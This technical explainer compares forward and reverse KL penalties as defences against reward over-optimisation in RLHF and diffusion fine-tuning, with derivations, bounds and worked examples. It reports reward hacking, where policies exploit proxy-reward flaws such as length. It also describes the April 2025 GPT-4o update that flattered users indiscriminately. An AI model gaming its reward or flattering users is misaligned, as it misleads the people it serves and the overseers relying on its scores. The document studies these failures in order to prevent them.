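# Forward and Reverse KL Penalties Against Reward Over-Optimisation in Policy Fine-Tuning

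## Reward models, over-optimisation and the two KL penalties

A KL penalty is a term in a generative model's training objective that penalises the model for moving away from a trusted distribution. Developers add one when they fine-tune a language, image or video model to score well on a learned measure of quality, because enough training against such a measure tends to produce outputs that score highly but are bad. The penalty is called reverse if it averages over the model's own outputs and forward if it averages over those of the trusted distribution.

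Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tasks where people can tell a better output from a worse one but nobody can write down a formula for a good output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, often by showing people two outputs for the same prompt and recording which one they prefer, and train another model to predict those choices. Third, they adjust the first model so that its outputs score well on the second. The model being adjusted is the policy, written π, which one can treat as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The model that scores the outputs is the reward model, and its score R is called the proxy reward because it stands in for human judgement.

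In the last step, the policy repeatedly generates outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. Developers use the same process for diffusion models, which generate images and video by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. The reward model then scores the finished image or video.

### Where the proxy reward goes wrong

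A reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons, and its scores are reliable only for outputs that resemble those comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will learn that longer is better, and its scores will keep rising with length even after extra length stops helping. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, make the same point about images and video, where most reward models are accurate only near real data. Fine-tuning changes the policy's outputs, and the reward does not keep them near that data.

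An inaccurate proxy reward still pushes the policy the right way when it ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image diffusion models, attributes the damage to pairs of outputs that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. When these pairs start to dominate, the result is reward over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is also called reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out data for the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy improves on the proxy even on held-out data, but the proxy no longer tracks what users want.

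His main example from language models is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and rolled back three days later. The updated model validated nearly anything. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied with admiration. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during reinforcement learning that signal outweighed the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and A/B testers preferred the new model. Expert testers reported that something felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

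The image case in *PRDP* (2024) is simpler because the reward's flaw is visible in advance. The reward was an aesthetic predictor that takes only the picture as input, so a generator can ignore the prompt without lowering its score. After long training on 45 animal names, a model fine-tuned without a KL penalty produced similar images for every prompt. The paper's method, which includes a KL penalty, kept the pictures matched to the prompts.

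Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·log d), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of a KL divergence, defined below) and b shrinks as the proxy model grows. An explicit KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimisation, did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance. Its effect was similar to stopping the run early, though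 Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also considered the amount of preference data. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K passes about log M, more divergence adds no gain and risks over-optimisation, and raising that threshold takes many more comparisons because it grows only logarithmically. Their tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and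 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they cannot distinguish √log M from log M. The tests used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so how well the law applies to real fine-tuning remains open.

### The two penalised objectives

The distribution from which a penalty discourages departure is the anchor. It may be a reference model, meaning a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It may also be a data distribution, written p, which is whatever distribution lies behind a fixed set of real or synthetic examples. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over outputs y,

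KL(P‖Q) = E_{y∼P}[log P(y) − log Q(y)].

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of how much higher an output's log-probability is under P than under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is over outputs from whichever distribution comes first. If an anchor splits its probability evenly between two outputs and a policy π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then, with natural logarithms, KL(π‖anchor) is about 0.37 and KL(anchor‖π) is about 0.51.

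Either quantity can serve as the penalty. With β as its weight relative to the reward, the objective with a reverse KL penalty is

E_π[R] − β·KL(π‖anchor),

and the objective with a forward KL penalty is

E_π[R] − β·KL(anchor‖π).

Training maximises one of the two objectives, averaged over prompts. Both have the same reward term, an average over the policy's own outputs, but their optimal policies differ even with the same anchor and β.

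"Forward" here means that the anchor is the first argument of the KL divergence. Ye and colleagues use the names this way, and so does *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. The labels are only a convention and may be swapped elsewhere, so the order of the arguments is the thing to check.

### Direction, anchor and sampler

Setting up a KL penalty means choosing an anchor and a sampler as well as a direction, and a phrase such as "reverse KL regularisation" usually implies all three. The anchor may be a model or a body of data. The sampler is the source of the outputs used to measure the penalty during training. Samples are on-policy if they come from the current policy and off-policy if they come from anything else, such as a dataset.

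| Penalty | Direction | Anchor | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual RLHF recipe | reverse | reference model | policy |
| Data anchoring | forward | data | data |
| Forward KL to a reference model | forward | reference model | reference model |
| Implicit penalty in PPO | forward | recent copy of the policy | recent copy of the policy |

In the usual method, as Lambert describes it in *Lecture 10*, the policy generates text, the policy and the reference model each assign it a log-probability, and the difference estimates the reverse KL. Data anchoring uses examples instead. Ye and colleagues' Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL) adds the ordinary diffusion training loss on a dataset to the reward objective. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) classifies DDRL as data anchoring and contrasts it with the standard reverse KL to a reference model.

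The last row of the table shows how easily one run can combine both KL penalties. Gao and colleagues note that the objective of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, contains an implicit penalty on KL(π_old‖π), where π_old is a recent version of the policy. A run that uses PPO with the usual recipe therefore has a reverse penalty towards the original model and a forward penalty towards a recent version of the policy.

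The choices of anchor, KL direction and sampler tend to go together. A dataset provides examples from p but no way to compute p(y) for an output the policy generates, which the reverse KL requires. The forward KL needs only the policy's log-probabilities on the examples, because the term involving log p does not change with the policy. This is also why an ordinary supervised loss can be used to minimise it. Direction and sampler are linked more loosely. The KL is defined as an average over its first argument, but an average over the anchor can be estimated from the policy's samples by weighting each one by anchor(y)/π(y), provided the policy gives some probability to every output the anchor can produce. The weights become very noisy when the policy rarely produces outputs that the anchor produces often.

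Distinguishing KL direction, anchor and sampler matters when interpreting the evidence. Ye and colleagues attribute reward hacking in diffusion models mainly to the sampler, because a penalty measured on the policy's own outputs relies on the reference model in regions where that model had little training. But switching from the usual recipe to data anchoring changes all three at once, so if data anchoring performs better, we cannot tell from that result alone which change caused the improvement.

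KL penalties are also less common than they were. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 contain no KL penalty towards a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-workers found that a small penalty made collapse during training less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. He attributes the change partly to the fact that much of this training now takes its reward from a program that verifies answers, which is much less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model. This explanation does not apply where the reward is a learned model of human taste, as in much image and video work.

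### A penalty is not a fit to a target

KL divergence is also used in machine learning to fit a model to a target, where a perfect fit brings the divergence to zero. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, does this by minimising KL(data‖π), a forward KL. A KL penalty instead keeps the policy near an anchor while the reward pulls it away, and training settles where the reward and the penalty balance.

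Both roles can appear in a single objective, which makes them easy to confuse. Lambert derives the standard identity for the reverse penalty. Multiplying the anchor's probability of each output by exp(R/β) and normalising gives the exponential tilt of the anchor, written π*. Maximising E_π[R] − β·KL(π‖anchor) is then the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). The penalty measures distance to the anchor, while the objective as a whole fits the policy to π*.

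The terms "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" come from fitting a model to a target distribution. A mode is a group of similar outputs that together hold a sizeable share of the probability. Suppose the target has two modes and the model is too simple to represent both. The forward KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the target produces often, so the best fit spreads over both modes. The reverse KL averages only over the model's outputs, so the best fit can concentrate on one mode and miss the other. If the model is flexible enough to match the target exactly, the best fit is the same for both directions.

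Many papers still apply the terms "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" to KL penalties. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the reverse KL in reinforcement-learning objectives mode-seeking, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* calls a forward penalty mode-covering. The second label is a fair description of the penalty, which grows when the policy neglects outputs that are common under the anchor, but the trained policy does not necessarily cover the anchor's modes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from mathematics and experiments that the intuition behind these terms transfers poorly. The direction of the KL determines which family of distributions the policy moves towards, but how many modes survive depends mainly on β and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

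Suppose two modes each hold half of the anchor's probability and earn the same reward. The exponential tilt multiplies both by the same factor, so the optimal policy under the supposedly mode-seeking reverse penalty keeps them at half each for any β. Now suppose one mode earns one unit less reward and the penalty is a forward one with β = 0.01. The optimal policy then gives the lower-reward mode some probability, but at most 0.5% by a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which few people would call covering the mode.

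## What each direction charges for: lost modes and added outputs

A policy can depart from its anchor by dropping some of the anchor's outputs or by adding outputs that the anchor never produces. The reverse KL gives a finite penalty for dropped outputs and an infinite penalty for added ones. The forward KL does the opposite. The calculations below give KL values in nats and assume exact knowledge of the anchor's probabilities, although in practice a reference model can be badly wrong about outputs unlike its training data.

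### The cost of a clean change

Suppose a mode holds a share m of the anchor's probability. The policy drops it and otherwise keeps the anchor's proportions. The remaining probabilities must still sum to one, so every remaining output now has probability anchor(y)/(1 − m). Its log-probability is higher than under the anchor by −ln(1 − m). That difference is the same for everything the policy can produce, so it is also the average:

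KL(π‖anchor) = −ln(1 − m).

Losing a mode with a tenth of the anchor's probability adds 0.11 nats to the reverse KL, and losing one with half adds 0.69. The forward KL averages the log-ratio over the anchor's outputs, including those in the lost mode. The policy gives those outputs zero probability, so their log-ratio is infinite and the forward KL is infinite too, however little probability the anchor gave the mode.

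Now suppose the policy keeps all the anchor's modes but moves a share ε of its probability onto outputs that the anchor never produces. Each of the anchor's outputs keeps a fraction 1 − ε of its old probability, which gives

KL(anchor‖π) = −ln(1 − ε).

The reverse KL is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces an output to which the anchor gives zero probability.

| Change to the policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
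|---|---|---|
| Drops a mode of anchor mass m | −ln(1 − m) | infinite |
| Moves a share ε to outputs outside the anchor's support | infinite | −ln(1 − ε) |

This is why the reverse KL is often called "zero-forcing" and the forward KL "zero-avoiding". However, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-forcing" for the forward KL.

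A language model gives almost every output some positive probability, so in practice the infinite entries mean penalties that keep growing as a probability approaches zero. For images, an infinite KL can be misleading. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if real and generated images lie on two thin surfaces that do not line up perfectly, both KL divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. Adding noise to the images, as diffusion training does, spreads out both distributions and removes the problem.

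The finite entries in the table are small but not zero. When a policy drops a mode, the lost probability moves to the remaining outputs and raises their terms in the reverse KL. A policy that keeps only a mode with 1% of the anchor's probability has a reverse KL of at least −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, correctly states that outputs with zero probability under the policy contribute zero to the reverse KL, but it does not follow, as the paper concludes, that a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding claim about the forward KL, that it puts zero penalty on probability where the data has none. That is also true only of individual terms, since the added probability has to be taken from other outputs.

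*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) more accurately describes the reverse KL as only mildly penalising low density on likely data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, points out that the reverse KL does not favour collapse by itself. In fine-tuning, the reward creates the pressure to drop modes, and the reverse KL only weakly resists it.

The forward KL penalises bad additions just as weakly. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) considers a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and from a bad one, such as white noise, the other 99%. The mixture's average log-likelihood is lower than the good model's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, whereas the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even on images of 32 by 32 pixels. If the good model were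 the anchor and the mixture were the policy, the forward KL would be at most 4.61 nats, even though 99% of the policy's outputs would come from the bad model.

### Bounds for any set of outputs

Real policies seldom drop a mode completely while leaving everything else in proportion. A more general result applies to any event E, meaning any set of outputs, such as all answers in French or all images that contain a person. It rests on the data-processing inequality. As Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, explain, transforming data can only reduce the ability to tell two distributions apart. One such transformation replaces each output with a yes or no according to whether it belongs to E. What remains is a KL between two distributions over two outcomes. If the probability of "yes" is a under the first and b under the second, it equals

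kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The inequality then gives, for every event E,

KL(π‖anchor) ≥ kl(π(E), anchor(E)),

KL(anchor‖π) ≥ kl(anchor(E), π(E)).

Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, prove the forward version by splitting the full KL into the two-outcome KL plus a weighted average of the divergences inside and outside E. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) states the same identity as the chain rule for KL. The weighted average is never negative, and it is zero when the policy changes only the total probability of E and keeps the anchor's proportions inside and outside it, as the clean changes above do. Dropping a mode has a reverse KL of kl(0, m) and adding new outputs has a forward KL of kl(0, ε), which is why the two formulas look alike.

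For the reverse KL, the bound puts a ceiling on how often the policy can produce outputs that are rare under the anchor. If KL(π‖anchor) is at most K, the argument of Gerchinovitz and colleagues gives

π(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/anchor(E)).

If the anchor produces an event once in a million outputs and the reverse KL is at most K = 1 nat, the formula limits the policy to producing that event in 12.3% of outputs. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically lowers the limit to 9.5%. A forward KL of 1 nat would allow about 63%.

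That ceiling can be loose, because it depends on the logarithm of the event's rarity. Once K reaches ln(1/anchor(E)), there is no ceiling. For example, a policy at a reverse KL of 10 nats could draw every output from a set that the anchor reaches about once in 22,000 samples.

A limit on the forward KL sets a minimum probability for outputs that are common in the anchor. If a set of outputs E has half the anchor's probability and KL(anchor‖π) is at most 1 nat, the policy must give E at least 3.5%. A 1-nat limit on the reverse KL sets no such minimum, because a policy can drop E entirely with a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats.

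At small KL values, the two directions give similar protection to common modes. Pinsker's inequality holds for both: the policy and the anchor cannot differ in the probability of any event by more than √(KL/2). If either KL is 0.02, no event's probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points. *TMPO* presents this bound as a guarantee of diversity that training with a reverse KL cannot offer, but the bound applies to reverse KL as well.

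### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are both good, and H contains a flaw that the reward model scores too highly. The anchor gives A, B and H probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001. One policy almost never produces B, and another moves a tenth of its probability to H.

| Policy | A | B | H | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost drops B | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
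| Moves a tenth to H | 0.54 | 0.359 | 0.101 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

For the policy that almost drops B, the forward KL comes almost entirely from B, which contributes 0.399·ln(0.399/0.001), or 2.39. A contributes −0.31 because the policy now produces it more often than the anchor, and H contributes nothing. In the reverse KL, B has a weight of only 0.001, so its term is close to zero. The total of 0.50 comes from the increase in A and is close to the 0.51 that −ln(1 − m) gives for dropping B completely.

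For the policy that moves probability to H, the reverse KL contains a term of 0.101·ln(0.101/0.001), or 0.47, for H. Small negative terms for A and B bring the total down to 0.37. The forward KL weights H by only 0.001, so its total of 0.10 comes from A and B, each of which has lost about a tenth of its probability.

The policy that loses B has a higher reverse KL than the one that exploits the flaw, because the anchor gives H once in a thousand times, which is not especially rare. If the anchor's probability for H fell below roughly 0.03%, the exploiting policy would have the higher reverse KL. If that probability were one in a billion, with B taking up the difference, the reverse KL of the policy that moves a tenth to H would rise to about 1.77, while its forward KL would stay near 0.10, at 0.106. Making H a million times rarer adds about 1.4 nats to the reverse KL, or 0.23 for each factor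 of ten.

These are only the penalties. Which policy training would favour also depends on the rewards and on β.

### What each penalty prevents in practice

A forward KL penalty mainly keeps the policy from losing what is common in the anchor. If a third of an image dataset consists of illustrations and the reward model scores photographs higher, the forward KL rises steeply as the policy stops producing illustrations. It also rises if the policy stops depicting a subject, or if a language model loses skill at a task that the dataset covers but the reward does not measure. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports results that fit this account in language models trained on tasks with checkable answers. Training with a reverse KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while a forward penalty kept several. Models trained with a reverse penalty, or with none, also forgot earlier abilities.

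A forward penalty protects outputs according to how common they are, whether or not they are good. Jha and colleagues make a similar point about supervised fine-tuning, which fits the frequencies of the demonstrations without explicitly separating correct ones from incorrect ones. A forward penalty towards the same data would also protect its common mistakes.

The forward KL penalises new outputs only lightly, which can help or hurt. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes a forward penalty to let the policy find solutions outside the reference model's support. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses one for a similar reason, with an anchor that is a rough heuristic derived from the current policy. The paper argues that a forward penalty stops the policy from discarding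 plausible tokens (the units of text a language model generates) without making it imitate the anchor closely. Both arguments depend on the reward distinguishing good new outputs from bad ones, which is a safer assumption when a program verifies the answers than when a learned reward model scores them.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*, describe a drawback of the forward KL in simulated robot control. They train a controller on recordings from several earlier controllers, which sometimes took quite different actions in the same situation. The recorded actions then form two clusters with a gap between them. The forward KL barely penalises probability in the gap, because the data has almost none there, so the new controller can take actions that none of the old ones took. The reverse KL penalises those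 actions directly. The problem arises partly because simple controllers, unlike large generative models, often cannot represent two separate clusters. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes the same problem in language models, where fitting a target with a forward KL can leave noticeable probability on unlikely or low-reward outputs.

A reverse KL penalty mainly prevents outputs that the anchor would hardly ever produce, such as gibberish that happens to score well or images with textures the anchor doesn't generate. It does much less to prevent flaws that are already common in the anchor's outputs. Suppose the reward model overrates length and a fifth of the anchor's answers are very long. A policy that writes only very long answers, in the same relative proportions as the anchor, has a reverse KL of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Its forward KL is infinite, because it never produces the shorter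 answers. The forward penalty is therefore the stronger defence against this kind of over-optimisation, even though people usually associate it with preserving diversity.

### Why rare modes get little protection

The forward KL protects modes much less when they are rare in the anchor. It weights each output's log-ratio by the output's anchor probability, so a rare mode can shrink a great deal before the total changes much. If the policy makes a mode a thousand times less likely and keeps everything else in proportion, the forward KL is 2.46 nats when the mode held 40% of the anchor's probability, 0.059 when it held 1%, and 0.006 when it held 0.1%. A policy at a forward KL of 0.1 nats may therefore seem close to its anchor but have almost entirely lost a dialect or an artistic style that made up 1% of the data. The reverse KL protects rare modes even less, since dropping the 1% mode completely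 adds only 0.01 nats.

In principle, the forward penalty still keeps rare modes from shrinking disproportionately. The benefit of adding a little probability to a mode E depends on the ratio anchor(E)/π(E), which is as large for a rare mode as for a common one that has shrunk by the same factor. An exactly optimal policy would therefore shrink two modes with the same reward by the same factor, however rare one was.

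In practice, training estimates the penalty from a limited number of examples. With 64 examples in a batch, a mode that makes up 0.1% of the data appears in about one batch in sixteen, and the reward can push the policy away from it in all the others. A dataset of 1,000 independent examples has a 37% chance of containing no examples of that mode. In that case, the penalty has no term for the mode, and the policy can lose it without increasing the penalty.

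## Which policy each penalty makes optimal

For each penalty on leaving the anchor, a short calculation gives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. It treats each prompt separately and assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the optimiser finds the true maximum. Real training falls short of both assumptions, but the calculation helps distinguish problems with the objective from problems with the training.

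### The two formulas

Both derivations use a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the objective under the constraint that the policy's probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective, so the objective's derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every output the policy produces.

With the reverse penalty, the derivative is R(y) − β·ln(π(y)/anchor(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the exponential tilt:

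π(y) = anchor(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

With the forward penalty, the only part of the KL that depends on the policy is the average of −ln π(y) over the anchor's outputs. The derivative of the objective is therefore R(y) + β·anchor(y)/π(y). Setting it equal to a constant Λ gives

π(y) = β·anchor(y) / (Λ − R(y)).

Λ must exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be infinite or negative. The sum of the probabilities grows without limit as Λ falls towards the highest reward and shrinks towards zero as Λ rises, so exactly one value of Λ makes them sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this and credit a 2020 paper by Grill and co-authors with a similar solution for choosing among a finite set of actions. Λ has no general closed formula, but a computer can find it by trial and error in a few steps.

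Λ also has a simple meaning. Multiplying both sides of the forward formula by Λ − R(y) and summing over outputs shows that Λ equals the policy's average reward plus β. The formula then becomes

π(y)/anchor(y) = β / (β + E_π[R] − R(y)).

An output gains probability relative to the anchor if its reward beats the policy's own average, and loses probability otherwise.

Both formulas give a nonzero probability to every output the anchor can produce. This holds for the reverse KL even though it puts only a finite penalty on dropping a mode, because an exponential is never zero. A lower-scoring output's share falls exponentially with the reward gap divided by β under the reverse penalty, but only roughly in inverse proportion to the gap under the forward penalty. If all the gaps are small compared with β, the two optimal policies are nearly the same. If the reward is transformed first, the forward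 objective can also have the exponential tilt as its optimum.

### When the highest rewards lie outside the anchor's support

The forward formula assumes that the anchor can produce at least one of the highest-scoring outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues also work out what happens when it can't.

Under the reverse penalty, an output with zero anchor probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The forward KL has no term for such an output, so probability placed there earns the full reward and is penalised only because it leaves less for the anchor's own outputs. As their probability falls, the benefit of giving some back, R(y) + β·anchor(y)/π(y), rises. At the optimum, this benefit equals R_out, the highest reward outside the anchor's support, so each of the anchor's outputs has probability β·anchor(y)/(R_out − R(y)). The remaining probability is split in any proportions among the outputs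 outside the support with reward R_out. If β is large enough that the probabilities given by this formula would sum to 1 or more, no probability goes outside the support.

Λ is never below the highest reward of any output, inside or outside the anchor's support, and the average reward is still Λ − β. The optimal policy under a forward penalty therefore has an average proxy reward within β of the highest possible score. If a reward model gives a very high score to a strange image that no real dataset would contain, a forward penalty with a small β does almost nothing to keep an optimal policy away from it. Under the reverse penalty, the corresponding margin is β·ln(1/anchor(best)), where "best" is the top-scoring output. If the anchor produces that output once in a billion times, the margin is about 21β, which is wide enough that an optimal policy may almost never produce it.

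A training run must sample such an output before it can reinforce it, so training may stop long before it reaches the optimum under the forward KL penalty. Any protection from stopping early is due to luck or poor exploration rather than the penalty.

### The three answers with rewards attached

The three-answer example shows how large these differences are. The anchor gives A, B and H probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001. Suppose the proxy rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.0 for H, a flawed answer that the reward model overrates.

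| Policy | A | B | H | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| Reverse, β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Forward, β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Reverse, β = 0.02 | 8×10⁻⁹ | 4×10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 | 1.00 |
| Forward, β = 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.963 | 0.98 |
| Forward, β = 0.436 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

At β = 0.1 the forward penalty looks far worse. It leaves 81% of the probability on the flawed answer, H, against 17% for the reverse penalty, and it also gives B less probability. At β = 0.02 both policies mostly produce H, but the forward one still produces B 1.3% of the time, while the reverse one would produce it about four times in a hundred billion.

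Comparing the penalties at β = 0.1 is misleading because the same β does not make them equally strong. As β falls, H overtakes A at β = 0.33 under the forward penalty but only at β = 0.08 under the reverse penalty. A fairer comparison matches the two policies on proxy reward. A forward penalty with β of about 0.436 gives the same proxy reward as a reverse penalty with β = 0.1, and the policies are then much more alike. The forward policy gives more probability to B (29% against 16%) and slightly more to H (19% against 17%).

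B scores 0.1 less than A, so a policy that keeps more B must make up the difference with more H, because only H scores higher than A. Each policy is also closer to the anchor than the other when measured by the KL it was penalised with. The reverse KL is 0.78 nats for the reverse-penalised policy and 0.83 for the forward-penalised one, while the forward KLs are 0.28 and 0.21 respectively.

Policies matched on proxy reward are not always this similar. Suppose the anchor produces H once in a billion times and B's probability rises to make up the difference. The reverse penalty with β = 0.1 now gives A 80%, B 20% and H about two in ten million, for a proxy reward of 0.48. The forward penalty reaches the same proxy reward at β = 0.52, with 62% on A, 35% on B and 3% on H. If H is actually worthless and the other two scores are accurate, true quality rises from 0.46 under the anchor to 0.48 with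 the reverse penalty, but falls to 0.45 with the forward penalty. True quality under the forward penalty never exceeds about 0.464 at any β. Under the reverse penalty it reaches 0.495 at β = 0.04, though B's probability is then only 5%.

The better penalty in this example depends on how rare the flaw is under the anchor and how much losing B matters. An experiment that compares the two directions at a single shared β provides little evidence about either.

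### A bound on collapse

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a paper on training with checkable answers, contains an upper bound on the total probability that the optimal policy under a forward penalty gives to everything except the best mode. The proof takes one step from the forward formula. Let Δ be the reward gap between the best mode and the second best. For every mode except the best, Λ − R is larger than Δ, so its share is less than β·anchor/Δ. Adding up these shares gives

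1 − π(best) ≤ β·(1 − anchor(best)) / Δ.

In the example, the best-scoring answer is H and Δ is 0.5. At β = 0.1, the bound limits A and B to a combined probability of 20.0%, and they have 18.6%. At β = 0.02, the limit is 4.0% and they have 3.7%.

The paper gives a corresponding condition for the reverse penalty. To guarantee that H has at least 99% of the probability, β must be at most 0.005 under the forward penalty and 0.043 under the reverse one. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% requires dividing the forward β by ten, but the reverse β only has to fall to 0.036.

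*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* presents these conditions, with a similar one for the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), as the reason fixed penalties fail to prevent collapse. The conditions show that a large enough reward gap overwhelms any fixed penalty, but the forward formula also guarantees each mode a minimum share. Λ is at most β above the highest reward, so a mode whose reward is g below the best keeps a share of at least β·anchor/(β + g). For B at β = 0.02, this minimum is 1.29%, close to the true share of 1.33%. As β decreases, the share of a lower-reward mode shrinks in proportion to β under a forward penalty, but exponentially under a reverse penalty. The paper's bound is also uninformative when the top two modes have almost the same reward, since Δ is then close to zero.

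### The argument that the objective itself causes collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues use the two formulas to argue that people are wrong to blame the direction of the KL when a fine-tuned model loses diversity. They first consider fitting a model to a fixed target, where the best fit depends on the direction only if the model is too simple to match the target. In their simulations, a model with a separate probability for each of many outcomes recovered both peaks of a two-peaked target under either KL. Large generative models are similarly flexible, so they should be able to do the same if training reaches the optimum.

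Optimising a penalised objective differs from fitting a fixed target, because the anchor, the reward, β and the direction of the KL together determine the target. With the reverse penalty, training is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL to the exponential tilt. With the forward penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient is not that of a forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. A forward penalty therefore does not automatically produce the mode-covering behaviour of forward-KL fitting. The methods that do resemble forward-KL fitting sample many outputs, keep the high-scoring ones and train on them as ordinary examples.

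The remaining question is whether the target has many modes. Under the reverse penalty, the log ratio of two outputs' optimal probabilities equals the log ratio of their anchor probabilities plus their reward difference divided by β. If two outputs are equally likely under the anchor, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which the authors describe as a commonly used value, makes the better one e^100 times as likely, which they give as 2.6×10^43. Reward differences well within the error of any learned reward model then determine which output the target strongly favours.

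With the same numbers, the forward formula gives a very different result from the reverse one. If the two outputs share all the probability, the better one is about 200 times as likely as the other. Both target policies concentrate on the better output, but the weaker one keeps a share of 0.5% under the forward penalty and effectively nothing under the reverse penalty.

A different problem arises when outputs have equal rewards, as is normal when a program marks answers right or wrong. In both formulas, two outputs with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the anchor. If the anchor is 15 times as likely to solve a problem by one correct method as by another, the optimal policy has the same 15-to-1 ratio for every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't increase the rarer method's share of correct answers. An entropy bonus, a separate reward for spreading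 probability out, changes the ratio. If the bonus has the same weight as a reverse KL penalty, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1.

When two outputs differ in both reward and anchor probability, β determines which is more probable under the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a policy over 100 tokens and two high-reward modes. The mode with reward 0.75 was more probable under the anchor than the mode with reward 1.0. Their formula predicted that, under a reverse penalty, the policy's more probable mode would switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulations it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. With either penalty, forward or reverse, some values of β preserved both modes and others did not.

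The mathematics is sound, but it describes the optimal policy, and real training runs can lose more diversity than that policy would. In one of their experiments, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave either answer a reward of 1. The optimal policy would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The objective alone cannot explain this collapse unless the original model already gave nearly all its probability to one number.

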